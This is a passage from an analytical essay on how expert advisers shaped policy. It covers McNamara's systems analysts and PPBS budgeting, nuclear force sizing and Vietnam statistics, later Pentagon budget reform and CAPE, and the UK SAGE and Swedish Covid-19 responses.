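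McNamara had used statistics to plan bombing in the Second World War and then to manage Ford, so he was already looking for something like Hitch's method. Hitch and his RAND colleague Roland McKean had published it in 1960, in *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age*. A report by Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, proposed budgeting by function in the same year. Some version of the reform would probably have happened without Hitch, although perhaps more slowly and with less analysis. Hitch suggested introducing it over about 18 months, but McNamara wanted it to cover the whole defence budget in less than a year.

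Hitch and Enthoven's authority over the services came entirely from McNamara. Enthoven said that if the services had thought the new system was only his and Hitch's idea, they would have gone straight to McNamara, and it "just wouldn't have worked".

The analysts' most useful power was to write first drafts. A Draft Presidential Memorandum was a paper from McNamara to the president on one subject, such as strategic nuclear forces. It compared the options, recommended how many weapons to buy, and explained why. Enthoven's staff wrote most of these papers, and the Joint Chiefs and the service secretaries then commented. To change a recommendation, they had to persuade McNamara that the draft was wrong.

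### From missions to a budget

The Planning, Programming and Budgeting System, or PPBS, first applied to the budget for the 1963 fiscal year. Until then, the defence budget had listed money by type of spending, such as personnel, procurement and research, one year at a time. The Chiefs recommended forces without giving their cost, while budget officials recommended totals without saying what forces the money would buy. PPBS connected forces to their cost in five steps.

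1. Officials divided the defence effort into missions, such as strategic retaliation, the defence of North America, and the transport of troops by air and sea.
2. Under each mission they listed the programmes that served it, whichever service ran them. Polaris submarines, Minuteman missiles and B-52 bombers all came under strategic retaliation. Each programme carried its full cost, including crews, bases and maintenance.
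3. They projected forces and costs in a five-year plan, so that a weapon with a cheap first year could not hide an expensive fourth one.
4. Each year, the draft memoranda compared possible changes to the plan, the services replied, and McNamara decided.
5. The comptroller's staff turned the next year of the revised plan into a budget, using the old spending categories because Congress still voted money that way.

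The second step took the most power from the services. Enthoven remembered a neat Navy presentation in 1961 that calculated how many Polaris submarines the country needed from a list of targets. It never mentioned the Air Force, which then commanded most of the country's strategic nuclear weapons. Once submarines and bombers were in the same programme, the Navy could no longer request submarines without being asked what the bombers could already do.

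The service secretaries, the civilian heads of the services, lost even more power than the generals. According to *Civilian Control*, another chapter of Basha i Novosejt's book, each service now submitted its budget through its military chief, which left the secretaries with so little to do that Kennedy gave some of the posts to friends. McNamara also gained influence on foreign policy, because he could bring the president a single Defense Department position while the State Department was often divided.

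Enthoven called the method "analysis as the servant of judgment". When his staff did not know a figure, they usually ran the calculation three times, with a low, a high and a most likely value. If the answer barely changed, McNamara could ignore that uncertainty.

For example, the Army wanted to build a missile defence system to protect American cities and produced many pages showing that it would work. McNamara told Enthoven and the secretary of the Army to agree on the calculations or write down exactly where they differed. They found that most of the disputes hardly affected the result, including one over whether the system should abandon some cities at the last minute to defend others better.

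The result depended mainly on whether the Soviet Union would respond by adding warheads and decoys to its missiles. The Army had not considered this because it used official intelligence forecasts, which assumed the United States would have no missile defence. Enthoven credited McNamara with noticing the problem. Nobody had lied to McNamara, but he might have missed the assumption if his own staff had not done the calculations.

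Enthoven did not always give McNamara good advice. In 1961 he recommended that McNamara not demand to see every study done in the department, because the services would pressure their analysts to distort the studies. McNamara demanded them anyway and told Enthoven to keep them honest. Enthoven later said he was glad McNamara had overruled him.

### How much destruction was enough?

In *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), Enthoven and his former Pentagon colleague K. Wayne Smith published a table of the damage American retaliation would do to the Soviet Union. McNamara had used the same figures in his annual statements to Congress, and the Office of the Historian thinks Enthoven's office probably produced them. The last column below is derived from the others.

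| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet deaths (millions) | Share of population killed | Share of industry destroyed | Deaths per extra 100 warheads (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 15% | 59% | 37 |
| 200 | 52 | 21% | 72% | 15 |
| 400 | 74 | 30% | 76% | 11 |
| 800 | 96 | 39% | 77% | 5.5 |
| 1,200 | 109 | 44% | 77% | 3.3 |
| 1,600 | 116 | 47% | 77% | 1.8 |

Each additional warhead destroys less because the first ones hit the largest cities and later ones hit smaller towns. Industry is even more concentrated than people, so industrial damage levels off sooner. Going from 400 delivered warheads to 800 destroys only one more percentage point of industry. Cherwell had ignored this effect in his 1942 minute.

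McNamara's standard for assured destruction was the ability to kill 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. In the table, 200 warheads are enough for the lower figure and about 300 for the upper one. Counterforce had justified more American missiles whenever the Soviets built more. The assured destruction standard gave McNamara a reason to refuse them, because it depended on the number of large Soviet cities, which changed very little from year to year.

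The curve shows when additional warheads stop adding much damage, but not how much damage would deter Soviet leaders. Enthoven and Smith said openly that the standard was a "judgment reached by the Secretary of Defense" which the president, Congress and apparently the public had accepted. In 1965 McNamara told Congress that the United States should be able to kill a quarter to a third of the Soviet population and destroy two-thirds of Soviet industry, but he later changed the standard. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 1969 that political leaders would regard the loss of even one city to a hydrogen bomb as a catastrophic blunder. If he was right, the standard was far higher than deterrence required.

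### Where the figure of 1,000 Minutemen came from

The United States eventually built 1,000 Minutemen, land-based missiles that each carried a warhead of roughly one megaton. An analyst could easily choose assumptions that make the table support that number. For example, if half the missiles survived a Soviet attack and four-fifths of the survivors worked, 400 warheads would arrive, which is about the point where more warheads add little damage.

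This argument leaves out the rest of the American arsenal. When the United States had only 150 Minutemen, Time's *The Atomic Arsenal* counted 126 five-megaton Atlas missiles, 68 ten-megaton Titans, and 2,000 ten-megaton bombs for aircraft. The Navy was planning 41 Polaris submarines with 656 missiles. Many of these weapons would not have reached their targets, and a ten-megaton bomb destroys much less than ten one-megaton bombs. Even so, it is hard to justify 1,000 Minutemen from the table unless each part of the force has to meet the standard alone. Planners did use that test, as insurance against a Soviet breakthrough, but it was another judgment, not a result of the calculation.

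A bigger problem is that McNamara had settled on nearly the final number of Minutemen before he turned to assured destruction in December 1963. By then, Time had already reported that 800 more would join the 150 within two years, making 950. The Air Force had asked for as many as 3,000, and the head of Strategic Air Command, Thomas Power, had told Kennedy he wanted 10,000. Members of Kennedy's White House staff thought several hundred would be enough. In *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), the journalist David Halberstam describes a meeting at which McNamara agreed that the lower figure was right, but said that 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress without being murdered.

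Halberstam's account is secondhand, but Desmond Ball reached a similar conclusion in *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), the standard study of the missile programme. He found that the number of missiles came mainly from bargaining between McNamara, the Air Force, the White House and Congress. Analysis probably helped McNamara reject 3,000, since his staff could show how little the extra missiles would add, but it does not explain why he chose 1,000 rather than 600.

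The table was more useful for holding down the number of missiles afterwards. McNamara fixed the force at 1,000 in late 1964, and the number of land-based missiles stayed close to that for more than twenty years. But the limit did not apply to warheads, and in 1970 the Air Force began replacing some of the Minutemen with a model that carried three. McNamara had approved that change partly as an alternative to buying more missiles.

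### The numbers in Vietnam

Vietnam did more than anything else to discredit McNamara's methods. In *Rationalizing McNamara's Legacy* (2016), Fay, a defence analyst, calls the war the most infamous failure of the analytical approach. He quotes the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who singled out the use of enemy "body counts" as the main measure of progress even though officials widely acknowledged the counts were inaccurate. Gaddis added that even accurate counts would not have helped much, because they could not show how many deaths the Vietnamese communists would accept to win.

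McNamara can fairly be criticized for trusting the military's figures on the war in Vietnam. In 1962, after his first visit to South Vietnam, he said that every quantitative measurement showed that the United States was winning. The figures came from American and South Vietnamese officers, whose superiors judged them partly by those figures. McNamara had independent analysts to check the Navy's case for submarines, but nobody did the same for battlefield reports.

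It is less fair to blame the Systems Analysis office. Fay says the office was officially responsible for evaluating progress in the war from 1966. Enthoven, who headed it, said in December 1968 that his work had always concerned future forces. He wanted to extend analysis to military operations, "where it doesn't come in at all now, or doesn't come in very much". Enthoven had good reason to distance himself from the war, but the two accounts are partly compatible. His office began collecting statistics on the fighting and circulated regular reports on them from 1967. By then the United States had been bombing North Vietnam and fighting in the South for nearly two years, and the office had no power over how commanders fought.

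The systems analysts' studies of the Vietnam War were more sceptical than McNamara's public statements had been. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, was fighting a war of attrition, which meant killing enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam could replace them. In the spring of 1967 he asked for up to 200,000 more troops. Enthoven's staff read reports of 56 engagements from the previous year and found that the enemy had started the great majority of them. This meant the enemy could control its losses by deciding when to fight, so sending more Americans would not necessarily raise them.

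Enthoven then worked out what would happen if Westmoreland's assumptions were correct. According to the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, he told McNamara that 200,000 more troops might at best raise enemy losses to about 3,700 a week. That was about 400 a week more than the enemy could replace, so wiping out the enemy's forces would in theory take ten years.

McNamara opposed the full request, and President Johnson approved about 55,000 troops. The study may have strengthened McNamara's case, but it doesn't clearly pass the test of adoption. McNamara already doubted the war, and sending 200,000 men would have forced Johnson to call up the reserves, which he was determined to avoid. The United States also kept trying to wear the enemy down.

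### The Chiefs, the Senate and Laird

The Joint Chiefs resisted McNamara mainly through their right to speak to Congress. In 1962 he tried to cancel the B-70, a new Air Force bomber, and the House Armed Services Committee prepared to order him to spend money on it. Fay writes that the committee backed down only because Kennedy intervened. McNamara also made the Air Force and Navy share a new fighter, the TFX, and chose General Dynamics to build it when the services preferred Boeing. The Senate opened an investigation, and the aircraft's rising cost embarrassed McNamara, who had promised savings.

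The Chiefs learned not to give McNamara disagreements to exploit. General Maxwell Taylor, who became their chairman in 1962, said it was amazing how few splits they had had, because the other Chiefs knew he was close to McNamara and would never bring the secretary a paper he could not support. The number of times McNamara overruled the Chiefs would therefore understate his power over them. After Taylor left, unanimity worked in the Chiefs' favour. The administration had asked Congress for about $80 billion in 1967, and in 1968 the Chiefs agreed on a force that would have cost $110 billion. Enthoven thought such agreement meant that each service had accepted the others' requests, and said he worried more when the Chiefs were not arguing.

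Two Senate inquiries in 1967 put the civilians on the defensive. In one of them, a subcommittee under John Stennis held hearings in August on the bombing of North Vietnam. The Chiefs and other commanders said that civilian restrictions were weakening the campaign, and McNamara replied that no amount of bombing would stop the North from supplying its forces. The subcommittee sided with the commanders, and Johnson allowed attacks on more targets. McNamara may well have been right, but the senators were relying on officers he had spent six years overruling. That autumn, under pressure from the Chiefs and Congress, he also announced a small missile defence system, though most of his speech explained why a large one would not work.

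The other inquiry, led by Senator Henry Jackson, examined PPBS itself. Enthoven assured the senators that large mistakes about the cost of new weapons had become much less likely. Within about a year, many weapons turned out to cost far more than his staff had projected. He blamed changes in technology and the economy that their methods had not considered.

Enthoven's larger claim, that analysis had saved a great deal of money by stopping weapons the country did not need, is also hard to check because, as he conceded, any figure depends on what the government would otherwise have bought. For example, the decision not to defend cities against a Soviet missile attack saved tens of billions of dollars only if the government would have built the defences without his studies.

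McNamara left in February 1968. During that year's election campaign, Richard Nixon promised to root out the approach of the "whiz kids", as McNamara's young analysts were known. Nixon's secretary of defence, Melvin Laird, was a former congressman who wanted the Chiefs' cooperation. In 1969 Laird ended the system of draft memoranda. He instead gave each service a spending limit and let it draft its own programme, which Systems Analysis could then criticise. The office survived, and the services still had to fill in a five-year plan.

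Enthoven had predicted something close to this in December 1968. He thought a future secretary could destroy the system but would be foolish to do so, because command of the facts was the secretary's only real defence in political arguments. Laird kept his access to independent analysis, and he avoided many of McNamara's fights by giving up the first draft.

### Why PPBS died in the civilian departments

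In August 1965 Johnson ordered most civilian departments to adopt PPBS. He hoped to find money for his social programmes by managing government as McNamara managed defence. The Bureau of the Budget asked departments for statements of their goals, multi-year plans, and studies comparing alternatives. In June 1971 the Nixon administration told them in its routine budget instructions that they no longer had to submit these papers.

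Enthoven supported the order but doubted in 1968 that it could work quickly. He called it "an expression of a goal and a hope". The Pentagon had been able to use at least ten years of RAND's research, but most civilian departments had little comparable work and few people to do it. He also thought the Bureau of the Budget could not impose the system on a department whose head didn't want it.

Civilian secretaries also had less to decide than McNamara did. Congress had fixed much of their spending in law, often through payments that went automatically to states or individuals. McNamara could close a base or cancel a missile, but a secretary of health could not rewrite a grant formula, whatever a study found. Departments kept negotiating their budgets in the usual way while also producing the PPBS papers, so very little changed when they stopped producing them.

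The Pentagon used the five-year plan to decide which weapons to fund. After Laird's changes, the services also had reasons to protect it. Fay argues that they came to use the plan to claim future money. He cites the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who observed that when asking for more carries no penalty, "no participant has reason to stop lobbying for more". Fay concludes that McNamara left the Pentagon less efficient than he had found it. This is hard to establish because, as Fay himself says, a peacetime military has no measurable output. But it is plausible, as he suggests, that PPBS survived because the services McNamara had wanted to control found they could use it themselves.

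### The process and its analysts since 2024

The Pentagon still uses the system. In 2003 it added a stage to check what the money had achieved and renamed the system Planning, Programming, Budgeting and Execution, or PPBE. Critics now complain mainly that it is slow. A service starts planning a budget about two years before it can spend the money, which is a long time when buying software or drones.

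Congress set up a commission on the PPBE process in its defence law for the 2022 fiscal year. The commission's final report, in March 2024, made 28 recommendations, including replacing PPBE with a new Defense Resourcing System, according to Defense Daily's *Commission Reviewing DoD Budget Planning Releases Final Report*. The Pentagon was more cautious. Its *Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution Reform Implementation Report* (2025) set out 26 changes to complete by 2028 and promised to modernise a process that had served the department well for over 60 years.

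Several of those changes would let officials keep money for longer or move it between programmes more easily, and many require Congress to change the law. Between the 2020 and 2023 fiscal years, the Pentagon asked to start 61 new programmes partway through a budget year, and all four congressional committees concerned fully approved 43. Congress has an obvious reason to keep this control, since its members no longer direct money that officials can move freely. An opinion article in Breaking Defense described the commission's report as "incremental and conservative" and called the defence appropriations subcommittee "the last true believer in PPBE". It said that the appropriators had recently resisted an Army request for more flexible funding.

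Congress has passed some reforms. Its defense law for fiscal 2025 ordered the Pentagon to form a team to oversee the commission's recommendations, according to the Department of War's *Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE) Reform*. In December 2025 President Trump signed the law for fiscal 2026, which the Senate Armed Services Committee called a "historic reform" of budgeting and acquisition. However, Field (2025), in *An Industry Guide to the FY2026 NDAA*, noted that Congress had dropped some of the more ambitious acquisition changes from earlier drafts. War on the Rocks (2025) warned that the Pentagon's own acquisition reforms could fail if the 2027 budget did not request the money properly or appropriators did not agree. The American Enterprise Institute's *Durable Defense* (October 2026) still predicted that the reforms would fade without sustained support and structural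 changes.

Enthoven's office also has a successor, Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE). Congress established it in its present form in 2009 and gave it the job of estimating weapons costs independently. It had 157 staff and a budget of $67.9 million in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2024 NDAA* (2024).

That year CAPE was nearly abolished after a kind of dispute familiar from McNamara's time. Congress had called for more amphibious warships, and CAPE did not endorse the plan to build them faster. Defense One's *Here's how to fix the Pentagon's CAPE office* (2023) recounts that the House Armed Services Committee then voted 58 to 1 for a bill that would have abolished the office. The House passed the provision, but the final law followed the Senate, keeping the office and changing its director's duties.

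The argument resumed in November 2025, when the Senate Armed Services Committee questioned Michael Payne, CAPE's acting director and Trump's nominee to run it. Republican senators complained that the office had moved from analysis to advocacy, and the chairman, Roger Wicker, spoke of its "fractured relationship with Congress" (Bertuca, 2025, *GOP senators press nominee on cost assessment shop's 'biases'*). Defense Daily's *SASC Presses CAPE Director Nominee To Finish Required Reforms, Avoid Biases* reports that Payne acknowledged having seen cases of bias. In his written answers to the committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Michael Payne*, he promised to concentrate on the duties that the law gives CAPE.

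The senators may have been right about bias, but an office that tells Congress a ship is unnecessary will be accused of bias whether or not its analysis is sound. Payne also told them that CAPE's staff were "strained" and needed new technology, according to DefenseScoop's *Nominee for Pentagon CAPE director says office's workforce is strained* (2025). The Senate confirmed him on 18 December.

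## What happened when governments followed scientific advisers in the Covid-19 pandemic?

McNamara's analysts were full-time officials who drafted his decisions. Most of the outside scientists who advised the British government on Covid-19 were academics who did so alongside their regular jobs, often without pay, and they were supposed to leave policy to ministers. In the spring of 2020 they still seemed to govern daily life, because ministers kept telling the public that they were "following the science". Swedish ministers relied on experts at least as heavily, yet kept restaurants, shops and schools for younger children open.

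The fullest account of the British case comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public inquiry led by the retired judge Heather Hallett. It published its Module 2 report, on government decision-making, in November 2025.

### How SAGE's advice reached ministers

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, or SAGE, has no permanent members. The chief scientific adviser chairs it, and the UK government activates it through COBR, the committee that handles national emergencies. SAGE first met during the swine flu outbreak of 2009, according to the Institute for Government, a London think tank.

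Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, called a precautionary meeting on Covid-19 for 22 January 2020. He and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, chaired SAGE and drew up the first list of experts. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, counts 105 SAGE meetings over the next two years and more than 350 contributing scientists. One sub-group, SPI-M-O, compared epidemic models from several universities, and another, SPI-B, studied how people would behave.

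Officials sent SAGE questions, at first mostly through COBR's secretariat, and its sub-groups could also start work on their own. SAGE could estimate how many infections a measure would prevent, but not judge whether that was worth the lost jobs, because its role was limited to science. Some questions were too vague to answer, and the evidence wasn't detailed enough to answer others.

Ministers also failed to tell the scientists what they were willing to do. John Edmunds, a modeller at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, told the Inquiry that SPI-M-O was slow to study lockdowns in detail because it was not clear that "such radical measures were politically acceptable". Like the subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's article, the modellers neglected an option that might be refused, but they had to guess what ministers would accept.

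After each meeting the secretariat wrote minutes setting out a single view, and Vallance and Whitty approved them. An official review of the swine flu response had asked for advice in this form. Jonathan Van-Tam, Whitty's deputy, defended this approach, arguing that a prime minister who heard several opinions would ask which one to believe and then be relying on one person. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist on SPI-M-O, thought leaving out minority views gave ministers too few options. The minutes only occasionally stated how confident the scientists were, so a minister who read nothing else had some of the same trouble Churchill had with Cherwell's ten-line summaries.

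Scientists disagree about how much seeking consensus delayed their advice. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, put the delay at two days at most. Neil Ferguson, who led the modelling at Imperial College London, described a much longer delay in a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). On 11 February, his group published an estimate of the share of infected people who would die, but SPI-M-O did not include such estimates in its consensus statement until after 1 March because it wanted comparable figures from other groups. Hallett accepted Medley's estimate and judged the delay worthwhile.

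All of SAGE's contact with ministers went through Vallance and Whitty, who also briefed Boris Johnson, the prime minister, in person. They did not report ministers' discussions back to the scientists. This protected SAGE from political pressure, but James Rubin, who chaired SPI-B, said its advice often seemed to vanish into "a black hole". Vallance and Whitty could act as gatekeepers, although officials from other departments could sit in on SAGE's meetings and tell their own ministers what they heard.

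### Report 9

*Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon et al., 2020), published on 16 March 2020, compared ways of controlling the epidemic in Great Britain and the United States. Ferguson and his colleagues adapted a computer model that he and others had built years earlier for influenza. It simulates individual people, each with an age, a household and, where appropriate, a school or workplace. Infected people can pass the virus on at home, at school, at work or in the wider community. In the model, policies change how often people come into contact. Closing schools, for example, removes contacts between pupils but adds some at home.

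The main assumptions came from early data, mostly from China:

- Each infected person would infect 2.4 others at the start of the epidemic. The team also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6.
- The average time between one infection and the next was 6.5 days.
- About 4.4 per cent of infected people would need hospital treatment, and 30 per cent of those would need critical care.
- About 0.9 per cent of infected people would die.

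If nobody did anything to slow the virus, it would infect 81 per cent of the population. If 0.9 per cent of those infected died, Britain, with 65 million people, would have about 470,000 deaths. The full simulation projected 510,000 deaths in Britain and 2.2 million in the United States, not counting extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals.

| Policy | What it involved | Projected result in Britain |
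|---|---|---|
| No action | No restrictions and no change in behaviour | 510,000 deaths, with peak demand for critical care more than 30 times capacity |
| Mitigation | Isolating cases, quarantining their households and distancing for people over 70 | About 250,000 deaths, with peak demand still about eight times capacity |
| Suppression | Isolating cases and distancing for everyone, plus household quarantine, closing schools and universities, or both | Demand could stay within capacity, but the epidemic would return if the measures ended |

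Ferguson and colleagues concluded that suppression was the only viable strategy at that point, and that it might have to continue until a vaccine arrived, perhaps 18 months or more later. Governments could relax distancing when critical-care admissions fell and restore it when they rose, but in the simulation distancing was in force about two-thirds of the time. The team said it had not considered the economic or ethical implications of either strategy.

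The figure of 510,000 assumed no controls and no "spontaneous changes in individual behaviour", a scenario Ferguson and colleagues called unlikely, so it was not a forecast. But the model could not predict how much people would stay at home out of fear, without orders, and Ferguson later told the Inquiry that very few models are built to do so. This limitation probably made the difference between a legal order and strong advice look larger than it was.

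The report quickly became famous. By 18 March, Links Medicus' *Impact of Non-pharmaceutical Interventions to Reduce COVID19 Mortality and Healthcare Demand* (2020), a digest for doctors, linked to a CNN story whose headline said British and American strategies had shifted after the report. President Trump had announced national distancing guidelines the day the report came out, and Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House response, cited British modelling when she explained them. But the guidelines were advisory, and state governors issued the American stay-at-home orders.

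### From 13 to 23 March

In early March the British government planned to slow the epidemic rather than stop it, and the scientists largely shared this aim. SAGE's minutes for 13 March record a unanimous view that completely suppressing the virus would cause a second peak. The BBC reports that Vallance has since said the scientists were "wrong" to think they could adjust restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave.

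That plan proved unworkable before Report 9 appeared. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, it was clear by 13 March that there were several times more cases than the government had estimated and that its approach could overwhelm hospitals. Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, says he and Ben Warner, a data scientist who had been observing SAGE, told Johnson on 14 March that the country would need a lockdown.

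On 16 March SAGE advised the government to add more measures as soon as possible. That evening Johnson asked everyone to avoid unnecessary contact and told people to stay at home for 14 days if anyone in their household had symptoms. He closed schools and pubs on the 20th. On the 23rd he ordered people to stay at home except for a few permitted reasons.

Imperial's calculations contributed to this change, but their publication probably did not. Ministers' advisers had seen earlier versions, and the government's web page for the paper, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, describes the modelling as having informed policy "in recent weeks". Ferguson and colleagues wrote that they had reached their conclusion only in the last few days, after new figures from Italy and Britain, which were also alarming others, led them to double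 their estimate of the demand for critical care.

The policy's details also suggest that Report 9 was not the sole cause. The measures of 16 March resembled some of its options, but SAGE had already been discussing these. The order of 23 March went further than Report 9's strongest package, which reduced contacts at work by only a quarter and which the team described as falling short of a complete lockdown. Italy, Spain and France had issued similar orders by then, and the number of critically ill patients in London was rising fast, so Johnson would probably have ordered a lockdown at about the same time without Report 9. The modelling helped to end the old policy, but it does not clearly pass the test of adoption for the lockdown itself.

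### What "following the science" left out

Ministers used some version of "following the science" at 15 of the 30 government press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Hallett found that the phrase blurred the line between advice and policy and obscured ministers' responsibility for their decisions. Alex Thomas, an expert witness, told the Inquiry that ministers had used it as a "shield". Whitty thought it reflected a misunderstanding of how the government made decisions, since ministers also had to weigh economic, social and practical matters.

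Johnson said he had realised as early as 28 February that science could not settle the moral and political questions. His government used the slogan anyway, and it was also convenient for shifting blame. In June 2020 he sent Vallance and the health secretary a message about scientists who were now saying the lockdown had come too late, asking "why they didn't make their anxieties public at the time", according to the BBC's *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told*. The government had published none of SAGE's papers until 20 March.

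The slogan also exaggerated the scientists' power. On 4 July 2020 the government eased most restrictions in England, despite advice that this was risky. On 21 September SAGE put a short "circuit breaker" lockdown at the top of a list of measures to consider immediately. The day before, Johnson had met a group that included dissenting scientists and Sweden's state epidemiologist. He chose much weaker restrictions, then imposed a second national lockdown on 5 November. The Inquiry concluded that an earlier circuit breaker might have shortened that lockdown or made it unnecessary. Vallance and Whitty had the same access to Johnson in September as in March, and much better data, so access alone cannot explain why he acted on their advice in the spring.

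Johnson also had trouble understanding what they told him. In his private notes that July, Vallance wrote that the "PM struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". Hallett found similar difficulties among other ministers, who often treated scenarios as forecasts. When the government used worst-case scenarios to justify the November lockdown, the press attacked the modellers because the worst case had not happened.

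The Treasury was the natural source of rival advice, but it had no economic equivalent of SAGE. Clare Lombardelli, its chief economic adviser, told the Inquiry that the Treasury had never estimated the total cost of a lockdown, or of not having one. She said the uncertainties were too great because nobody knew how the virus itself would change people's behaviour. In a September briefing, the Treasury nevertheless called a circuit breaker "catastrophic" and advised the chancellor to "push back strongly", without analysing what would happen to the economy if infections kept rising.

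Treasury economists could have combined an epidemic model with an economic one. The Economics Observatory, a group of academic economists, asks why they chose not to, and describes the Treasury's analysis as considerably more opaque than SAGE's. A combined model would have depended on many doubtful assumptions, but so did Report 9, and outside experts could at least criticize its assumptions. Without a combined model, Johnson had to compare detailed projections of deaths with general warnings about the economy.

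Hallett was much kinder to SAGE, praising the quality of its advice and seeing no need for fundamental change. GO-Science (2024), the government office that runs SAGE's secretariat, had urged her to reach a similar conclusion. But she also criticised some of the judgments behind the advice. According to Pym, in *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment*, she found that containment had failed by 12 March and that Whitty had not wanted Britain to be the first country to abandon it.

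### Would a lockdown a week earlier have saved 23,000 lives?

The Inquiry summed up the response of all four UK governments as "too little, too late". It found that the lockdown should have begun on 16 March, and that this would have reduced deaths in England by 1 July 2020 by about 23,000, or 48 per cent. It also found that a lockdown might have been shorter, or unnecessary, if the government had brought in the voluntary measures of 16 March sooner.

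A week's delay matters a great deal when infections grow exponentially. Ferguson told the Inquiry that infections had been doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March. If they double every four days, they multiply by 2^(7/4), or about 3.4, in a week, so stopping the growth a week earlier would prevent roughly 70 per cent of the deaths in that wave. The Inquiry's figure of 48 per cent is lower, presumably because people had already cut their contacts after 16 March, which slowed the growth.

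The estimate matches one that Edward Knock and colleagues at Imperial, including Ferguson, published in 2021. They fitted a model to English data and calculated that an earlier lockdown would have reduced first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600. Their range for the second figure ran from 15,900 to 38,400, so an earlier lockdown could have prevented between about 10,000 and 33,000 deaths. The calculation also stops at 1 July, so it leaves out people who would have escaped infection in the spring but might have caught the virus and died the following winter, before they could be vaccinated.

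UnHerd (2025), a British opinion website, rejected the estimate as "simply not credible". It cited a review of many studies, which found that lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by about 3 per cent on average, and a study in *Health Economics*, which found that countries that acted earlier did not have lower excess deaths. These results count against a model that attributes most of the effect to the legal order. But the 3 per cent figure compares lockdowns with milder policies, under which people also stayed at home, so it does not measure the effect of a whole population changing its behaviour a week sooner. Countries are also difficult to compare because governments tended to act when they saw trouble coming, and because their epidemics were at different stages on the same date.

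The statistician Simon Wood raised a more specific objection in 2021. He worked backwards from the dates of deaths and argued that fatal infections in Britain had probably begun to fall before 23 March. If so, voluntary changes and the measures of the previous week had already reversed the epidemic's growth. Earlier action could still have saved thousands of lives, but it need not have been a lockdown. The Inquiry's own finding about voluntary measures is consistent with this. The 23,000 is best read as a rough estimate of the deaths that acting a week earlier would have prevented, and is much weaker evidence of the value of making people stay at home by law.

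### Sweden's Public Health Agency

Sweden's constitution bars ministers from telling a government agency how to decide a particular case or apply a law. The Public Health Agency was therefore unusually independent, and its state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, became the public face of the Swedish response. The agency could issue some rules itself, so it was more than an adviser. But the government could have rejected its recommendations on larger matters or asked parliament for new powers, and in the spring of 2020 it mostly followed the agency's advice.

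The agency relied on people to follow its advice voluntarily. Upper secondary schools and universities moved to distance learning, but younger children stayed in school. The government did not lower the limit on public gatherings to 50 people until 29 March.

In April 2020 a group that included researchers at Uppsala University adapted the Imperial model to Sweden and projected tens of thousands of deaths by July under the existing policy. Sweden recorded fewer than 6,000. Swedes had reduced their contacts far more than the model assumed, which suggests that Report 9's scenarios also left out much of what people would have done voluntarily to avoid infection.

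Sweden's Corona Commission (2022), which the government appointed to examine its response, gave a mixed verdict. It called the voluntary approach "fundamentally correct" because people kept more of their freedom than in many other countries. Over 2020 and 2021, Sweden had one of the lowest rates of excess mortality in Europe. But in the spring of 2020 its death rate was at times among the highest, and the virus spread through many care homes. AFP (2022) noted that Sweden had far more deaths per head than Norway, Finland or Denmark.

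The Commission concluded that Sweden's measures had been too few and too late. It thought Sweden should have temporarily closed restaurants, shopping centres and other indoor meeting places in mid-March. The agency had hoped to protect older people while the virus spread among others, but had no workable plan to do it. The agency had also demanded good evidence before acting, while the Commission thought a government facing an unknown threat should act first and adjust later.

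The Commission criticised ministers most strongly for their "too one-sided" dependence on the agency, where one person, the director-general, was ultimately responsible for the assessments. In July 2020 the government asked the agency for three scenarios covering a whole year, but it did not request regular updates until late November. On 8 October the government received information suggesting that things could get worse than the agency's worst case, but it did not immediately plan further measures. The Commission found it hard to understand why ministers had not demanded more of their experts.

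British and Swedish ministers could both say they had listened to the science, yet they adopted opposite policies. Each country's experts knew of the other's evidence but disagreed about how long people would tolerate restrictions, whether care homes could be protected and how much proof a government needs before it acts. Those are partly questions of judgment, so epidemiologists' answers to them deserve less deference than their estimate of how fast the virus spreads.

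### Published minutes, rival scientists and expiring laws

At first the British government kept SAGE's advice secret, much as it had kept Lindemann's bombing estimate secret for years. It normally released minutes only after a crisis had ended. Britain had no equivalent of the American law that had required most federal advisory committees to open their meetings and papers since 1972. Vallance pressed for publication, and the first papers came out on 20 March 2020. The names of most participants followed on 4 May, and all the minutes to date on 29 May. After that the government usually published within two weeks of each meeting.

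By then David King, a former chief scientific adviser, had set up Independent SAGE, a self-appointed group of scientists that discussed the pandemic in public. Susan Michie, a psychologist in the group who also took part in SPI-B, told the Inquiry that it was created mainly because of the secrecy around SAGE. The group gave journalists and the public a rival source of advice. But it also campaigned for particular policies, including eliminating the virus from Britain, and its name made it easy to confuse with the official body.

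Publication exposed many of the scientists to abuse and threats, and Whitty warned that the best experts might refuse to advise the government if being named put their families at risk. Hallett thought that the phrase "following the science" might have contributed to the abuse by giving the impression that scientists had made the decisions. The Treasury's advice remained unpublished, which strengthened that impression.

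Parliament was a weak check at first. Ministers imposed the English lockdown under a public health law of 1984, and the House of Commons did not approve the regulations until 4 May, nearly six weeks after they took effect. Ministers had to review the regulations at least every 21 days and let them expire within six months, but could replace them with new ones. Parliament passed a separate Coronavirus Act in less than a week. The Act had a two-year limit and required a vote every six months on whether to keep its temporary powers, and MPs renewed them each time. A threatened revolt by Conservative MPs in September 2020 achieved more, because the government promised to hold votes, where it could, before imposing major national restrictions. MPs voted on the November lockdown the day before it began.

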